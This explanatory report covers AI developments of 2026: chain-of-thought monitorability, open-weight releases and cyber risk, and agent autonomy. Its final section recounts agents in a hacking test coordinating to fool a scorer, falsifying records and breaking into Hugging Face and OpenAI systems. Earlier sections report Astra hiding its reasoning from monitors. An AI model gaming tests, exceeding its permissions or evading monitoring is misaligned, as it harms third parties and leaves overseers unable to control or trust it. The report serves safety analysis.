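Some of DiffusionGemma's reasoning still didn't appear in the finished text. The team asked for a number sequence, similar to the Fibonacci sequence, in which "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then changed it to "Gold".

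Engels and colleagues do not extend their reassuring result to future latent reasoning models, because it relies on details of DiffusionGemma. That model builds the numbers it passes on from the numbers that represent actual words, which keeps them close to language. A model with a different design might not stay close to language in this way. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers might also make the internal states much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design despite these findings. They doubt that this kind of decoding can fully replace written reasoning, and expect it to work less well as models get larger.

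It is unclear whether frontier models will move to latent reasoning. Engels and colleagues observe that writing out a token discards a massive amount of information, which gives developers a reason to avoid written reasoning. But models learn to reason in language from the start, and moving them to something better would probably take a great deal of training.

### OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. According to the article, the technique had improved Astra's performance but meant that less of the model's thinking would be visible. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about developers who might take the technique much further. The article did not present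 the reduced visibility as necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the Redwood paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His biggest concern was that a developer that loops its layers a few times can loop them more, until the model reasons almost entirely in internal numbers. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. A few researchers thought the alarm was overdone. One, who posts as xuan, compared a modest amount of looping to stacking a few more layers, which developers had done for years without anyone objecting.

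Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race to build models that can't be monitored. As Hashim noted, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. GPT-4, from 2023, could do so little in one pass that later models had to start writing notes, so a model at most twice as deep presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning.

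His figure rules out anything like the thousandfold increase in depth in the last row of the table above. It is less informative about how much the depth changed between Astra and the model before it. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. That would be a large jump by historical standards, since they estimate that depth normally takes years to double among openly published models. Outsiders also cannot check his figure, because OpenAI does not publish the designs of these models.

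The reply satisfied some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, called the clarification great news. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to get the industry to agree on a standard. Hashim reports that others thought no company should trade even a little monitorability for performance, because the value of the norm depended on nobody breaking it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to be careful about such changes. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

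OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought when it misbehaved, and was better at avoiding detection when testers told it to.

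Astra had also become much better at shaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI tests this by adding an odd instruction to an exam question, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented low scores on this test as a safeguard, on the grounds that a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't censor it to fool a monitor.

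Other results were more encouraging. OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems that it could solve only with at least 1,000 tokens of working, and asked it to hide that working inside an ordinary programming job. A monitor that could see everything the model wrote and did always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot conceal complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the danger is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This is a little too optimistic, because the written reasoning a plan requires may contain nothing incriminating, just as an embezzler can do sums on paper without noting what they are for.

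OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depend even partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be because less of Astra's reasoning was visible.

Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to Astra's architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki attributed the trend to causes that would affect any design: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and better pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper, reported that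 Astra's control over its chain of thought had grown during reinforcement learning (training by reward), which had not happened with earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

### How much models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well Astra solves maths problems in a single pass, with no chain of thought. The result is a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for problems at the limit of the model's ability. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute had little time for testing, and it warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

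Even a much smaller rise would matter, because whatever a model can do in one pass, it can do without leaving a record. In one of OpenAI's examples, testers asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. The two earlier models discussed the instruction and then wrote down their guess at the answer. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust floating in the air, and then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes few steps, so Astra didn't need to write them down.

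Greater depth can't fully explain such results. Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. The paper tracked two warning signs across different parts of development: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they control the one they write. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Both signs are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

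draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence for the same link. It finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pretraining and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought, and suggests that looping can add to the effect.

These findings suggest that using plain transformers is not enough to preserve readable reasoning. Developers will not give up reducing perplexity, because that is the purpose of pretraining. If lower perplexity lets a model do more without writing, some monitorability will disappear as capability grows, whatever the architecture. Architecture can still affect how quickly the rest disappears. A plain transformer may get better at using its 840 operations between tokens, but it cannot perform more of them, whereas a latent design has no such limit.

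### Interpretability by design

Architecture could also make models easier to understand than they are now. One proposal is to build systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Another is to build networks whose internal calculations people can follow directly, so that understanding a model depends less on what it writes.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried the latter in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others and contributes to many unrelated tasks, so it is very hard to say what any one unit is for. The team trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need.

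One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The parts that remained were few enough to read like a diagram. Some units detect a quotation mark and record which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information from the opening mark to the end of the text. On average, the circuits the team found in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance.

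A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. A developer whose computing power quadrupled every year would need between three and five years to close that gap. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. This design is therefore separable from speed but far from pace-neutral, and for now it is more realistic as a research tool. The team has early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that the sparse model helps explain the other.

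### Two kinds of commitment

Developers who want to keep reasoning readable could promise not to build certain architectures, or promise that their models will reach a certain level of monitorability, whatever their architecture. Both ideas have supporters within OpenAI. During the Astra dispute, Korbak wrote that he would love the frontier companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model, or one that is unmonitorable for some other reason. His colleague Micah Carroll thought it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability.

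The best argument for restricting architectures is that anyone with the plans can check compliance before training begins. A monitorability test comes after the developer has spent the money, when the pressure to release the model is greatest. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version of opaque serial depth with this in mind. They count a model's output as readable if the model first learned to produce that kind of output from human material and the developer has not since added new symbols or turned the text into a code for something else. Deciding this takes some judgement but doesn't require a finished model.

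A restriction should apply to depth rather than looping, because 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 layers run once. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly published model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any company's secret models exceeded twice that. If they are right, a limit of 34,000 would not affect anyone today, and plain transformers could keep growing for years before reaching it. The limit would still rule out a model that takes thousands of latent steps.

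However, a limit on depth misses a lot. A model's notes can degenerate into gibberish during training without any change in its depth, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore this so that their measure works in advance. The limit also doesn't account for the effect of lower perplexity. In other cases it can be too strict. It might exclude DiffusionGemma, which seems to be about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, and Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in their definition makes their measure overstate the depth of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

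A required level of monitorability avoids these problems because it concerns the result people care about. It would apply to a decline from any cause, and developers could meet it in whatever way they found cheapest, including the extra training that Bakker and Anwar propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). But monitorability is hard to measure. Sheffield and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which tasks to use or how hard testers should try to make the model hide something. The model may also affect its own score. Astra's measured monitorability fell when OpenAI's testers told it to be less monitorable, but did not rise when they told it to be more monitorable. A model that could raise its own score could pass the test and then hide its reasoning in use.

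OpenAI has made a loose commitment of the second kind. It wrote in Astra's system card that it would not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models stay aligned in new situations. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had crossed it.

The two commitments would work better together, just as Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measurements together. A limit on depth guards against a sudden move to latent reasoning, and a monitorability test can detect the gradual decline that the limit allows. A generous limit on depth is pace-neutral as long as the best models stay well below it, but requiring a fixed level of monitorability may slow development. If OpenAI is right that more intelligent models are harder to monitor, a developer that can't find a remedy will eventually have to hold back its next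 model.

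## Openness and published weights

After training a model, a developer has to decide who may have a copy. If strangers run the model on their own machines, readable reasoning offers little protection because no one there checks what the model writes.

### From closed to fully open

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing, since only the developer's staff use the model | Anything |
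| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or an API | Log or refuse requests, change the model, withdraw it |
| Open weights | Run, study and retrain their own copies | Publish a newer version |
| Fully open training | All of that, and also inspect or repeat the training with the original data and code | Publish a newer version |

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, whether or not its training data are. A developer can also open a model in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios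 reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

A developer can publish its weights while keeping its methods, test results and incidents secret, or do the reverse. OpenAI has not published Astra's weights, but it published the model's poor monitorability results and disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material out of their training data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

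Test results and incident reports help the public judge a model but are of little use to rivals building their own, so publishing them probably doesn't affect the overall speed of AI development. Publishing detailed methods could speed it up, because a good training recipe may help a rival more than an old set of weights.

### What publication changes

Nobody can recall published weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the controls that hosted access provides, including the ability to repair a weak safeguard. Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to the published copy, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

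Copies are also hard to trace. In a November report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare such models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, and expect models to be harder to find than radios on a cell tower.

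Customers benefit from the permanence that worries some people, because a downloaded model stays as it is, while a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one. Users of a downloaded model can also keep their data on their own computers, and they pay only for computing power. Such a model can be very cheap to run, for criminals as well as legitimate users. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

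Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues also list the spread of decision-making power as a benefit, since a few companies no longer decide how everyone may use and adapt AI. But the need for expensive hardware limits who can run a model like GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match frontier performance within about a year. Users also still depend on the developer for the next version. According to the House chairs, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

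### The marginal-risk test

Publishing a model that can help with a cyberattack may add little danger, because attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and older models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm people could do with a published model beyond what they could already do without it. Their test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists: specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, assess the existing defences, estimate the risk that publication adds, judge how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

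By 2026 there was better evidence on cyberattacks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due, and published the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Suppose the threat is a criminal who has gained a foothold in a small company's network and wants an AI system to do the rest. The best open model this criminal could already download was GLM-5.2:

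| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score for turning known software flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Much higher |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Only closed models had done this before. But it never gained full control of its target in the 41 software tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 of them on average. The US models were also stronger than the versions most criminals can reach, because the testers had switched off the safeguards used in the public versions.

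Kimi K3 would do worse against a well-defended firm than against the simulated company, which had nobody watching its network and no penalty for setting off alarms. Weakly defended firms could protect themselves with basic security measures, but many will be slow to adopt them. The results are preliminary and rest on few attempts, but they suggest that publishing Kimi K3 added a modest risk for small, poorly protected organisations and little for others. Even the hosted version attempted attacks when testers asked, so publishing the weights mainly removed Moonshot's ability to notice an attacker and cut them off.

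One weakness of the test is that its baseline moves. Suppose that with today's open models an attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time, and each of the next six releases adds five percentage points. Each release looks minor compared with the one before it, but after the sixth the attacker succeeds 40 percent of the time. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 about a month after the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and anyone assessing GLM-5.3 could have counted Kimi K3 as part of the existing risk. Assessors could avoid this by also comparing each model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

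Measured that way, the increase during 2026 was large. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The House chairs cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October by an attacker who reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These break-ins are evidence that criminals use open models, but the marginal risk depends on whether the attacker could have succeeded without one.

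Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy such a model in an emergency and most hospitals do not.

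### Safeguards that survive release

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material. The model learns to refuse, but the knowledge remains, so a little further training can bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University tried to keep a model from learning the material at all.

They chose knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous information. An automatic filter flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list. More than 90 percent of documents passed without being flagged. The team removed every flagged document in the strict version of the filter. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The team then trained models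 with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on all the text, each on 550 billion tokens.

When the models answered without a list of options, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the biological questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Filtering used less than 1 percent of training's computing power. By these measures, filtering has a very small safety tax and would hardly delay a new model.

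The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on relevant scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They resisted more than ten times as much of this further training as models with the best safeguards added after the original training. Filtering held up even when the team retrained the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, while one rival method, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful topics, soon failed. An ordinary customer might do this kind of retraining and undo the safeguard by accident.

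O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone who can retrain a model a little can probably retrain it more. They think a shortage of good material may be the real obstacle, since the harmless collection of papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document, although a person who already has the document gains less from the model. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The experiment used small models and quiz questions, so it is weak evidence about a frontier model acting as an agent in a laboratory.

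Biologists have legitimate uses for some of the knowledge that a filter removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes storing this knowledge in small, removable modules of the network for subjects such as virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module then leaves a model much like one that never saw the subject. With a single training run, a developer could publish this reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users.

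Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Deleting a module set back performance on its subject more in larger models, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. In a preliminary test on children's stories, the reduced model's general performance matched that of an ordinary model 94 percent of the way through training, a loss equivalent to about 6 percent of the training computation. However, the team tried to restore deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens of text, and expects a more determined attacker would partly succeed.

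These methods suit biology better than cyberattacks, which are the main worry about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Most people rarely ask a model for anything that requires knowing how viruses spread between mammals, but finding security flaws takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers want. Removing enough of that skill to make a model harmless to computer systems might also remove most of its commercial value.

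### The dispute of 2026

The dispute began when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang made his first post on X to oppose such a ban and shared the open-weights letter. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August.

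Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights strengthen competition and let customers avoid dependence on a single provider. It grants that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed models used everywhere would be single points of failure. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

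Amodei answered three days later in a statement for Anthropic. He agrees about competition and customers' control, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears that attackers would benefit more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

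Amodei also thinks a ban would not reach bioterrorists and hackers, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He worries more about an authoritarian government building powerful AI for its own army. A ban would not prevent that either, because such a government does not need to publish the weights.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of wanting to shut out cheaper competitors, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Companies were not always consistent. OpenAI signed the letter in July, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked tight control of AI as "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's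 *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

In Congress, the debate over open models has been as much about China as about openness. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairs also recommend building an American alternative. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairs' three examples, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, used such models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

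An American alternative would address the chairs' concerns about Chinese influence and dependence, but it would do nothing about misuse. Criminals can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a better model will be more useful to them.

### How far behind open models are

In 2026 the best open models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones:

| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
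|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2 fits this range. CAISI rated the June model's overall ability as similar to that of a US model from December, and its cyber skills as similar to those of one from February. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with tests whose questions are secret, though technical faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate that difference. The estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the overall gap had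 widened slightly.

### Followers and leaders

Published weights speed up followers, because a company that downloads a strong model can improve it without paying for the training that produced it. Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The House chairs say that major Chinese developers collected answers from closed American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier, but not past it, and he considers the supply of advanced chips the more important limit. If he is right, Chinese developers would slow down only a little if American companies stopped publishing weights.

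Published weights affect the leading developers less directly. They can learn little from an open model that is several months behind, but it competes with them for customers. Lost sales could slow them down by leaving less money for research, or the competition could push them to release better models sooner. Both effects are plausible, and estimates of how far open models lag don't show which is larger.

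Close followers also make it harder for leaders to slow down on purpose. The economist Christian Catalini responded to the pacing letter by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Followers that rely on distillation would have to slow down somewhat, because they would have no better model to copy, but those with enough chips and ideas of their own could carry on.

If the followers did carry on, pacing would give defenders less time to prepare. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose the gap is six months and the leaders delay their next model by three, while the followers keep to their schedule. The open model arrives on the same date, but defenders have had a closed equivalent for only three months instead of six.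 Leaders could avoid this by giving defenders the new model on the original date and delaying only its wider release.

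## Agent autonomy

A model's developer first decides whether to build a system that pursues goals. Whoever runs the model then has to decide how much it may do without approval.

### Capability, permission and agency

A system's capability is what it can do, and its permission is what it may do without a person's approval. Its agency is whether it pursues goals. A weather model has a lot of capability but no agency, because it predicts storms without pursuing a goal. A coding agent that needs approval for every command has capability and agency but very little permission.

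Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy, or how much it is permitted to do without its user, separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple. They define agency as the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on a system's tools. A program that does sums in the background all day without supervision therefore has high autonomy but low agency, because its only tool is a calculator. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that approving an action does not make it reversible. For example, if a manager approves the deletion of a database, restoring it still requires a backup.

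Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as capabilities progress. The two views are compatible. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful, since there is no point in leaving an agent alone for a day if it goes wrong after ten minutes. Below that limit, people can choose how much autonomy to give an agent.

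Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Here is how an agent might fix a bug that makes an online shop charge sales tax twice:

| Level | User's role | Fixing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer finds the fault and writes the fix, and the agent suggests lines of code on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any time |
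| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the programmer how the shop rounds its prices |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for permission to change the live website |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds the bug, fixes it and updates the website while the programmer watches |

The same model could do the job at any of the five levels, so autonomy is easy to separate from the speed of development. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the level at which an agent operates, so that other developers know what to expect of it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

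### How much autonomy people grant

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. The median time the agent worked before stopping stayed fairly stable at about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

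The figure rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model release, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that users were also choosing to grant more independence. It then dipped slightly from mid-January. In a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that the number of users doubled, which may have changed the mix, and that people came back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. So the figure also depends on who is using the agent and for what.

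*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that users let the agent carry out every action without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate explains why people step in less, but it doesn't show that stepping in less improved the results, because the models also improved over those months.

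### The break-in at Hugging Face

By July 2026 OpenAI was running some agents for days at a time. That month it disclosed a break-in that began with a test. The most detailed account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

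Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of cases, the intended flaw can't produce the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

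On the evening of 8 July, one agent found a place where others could read what it wrote, and later posted a request for ideas about its impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

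The agents did this as a group. One agent with a large remaining budget, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], organised hundreds of others into projects, such as swapping the target software for an easier version or falsifying the records of what they had done. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It also had recruiters find agents that were running out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent received permission for such an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath".

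Agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because it might hold records of other attempts at similar tests. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents discovered flaws in the company's systems and began running their own commands on its servers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the board joined in, and about 700 took part altogether. By early 12 July they had reached private databases and code.

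A large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, then stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Over the following days, agents turned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

METR had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 of the agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Helping their peers was among the reasons for 21.

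Many agents also recognised that the attack was unauthorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen passwords. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though the agents were already carrying out a much more serious break-in.

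The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because METR could match a sample of the messages to the agents that wrote them. The motives are less certain, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

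### Which permissions made it possible

The agents officially had few permissions. They could install software packages, which was enough to set up the message board because the service supplying the packages did not isolate its users from one another. Everything after that broke OpenAI's rules. A rule against using the internet limits an agent only if the agent obeys it or a technical barrier stops it, and these agents disobeyed the rule without any barrier stopping them.

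In practice, the agents could run for days without needing human approval for any of their actions, and OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that would have caught them. This amounts to level 5 on Feng's scale, where the user's role is to observe, except that nobody was observing.

OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on. An approval step would have helped only if the right party had to give the approval. At level 4 of Feng's scale, the user who approves an agent's actions may itself be an AI system, so the agent is not necessarily under human control.

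After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the set-up affects a model's behavior even when the model stays the same. But a reduction of that size may not be enough for a large group of agents, since a hundredth of 700 agents is seven and a single agent started the message board.

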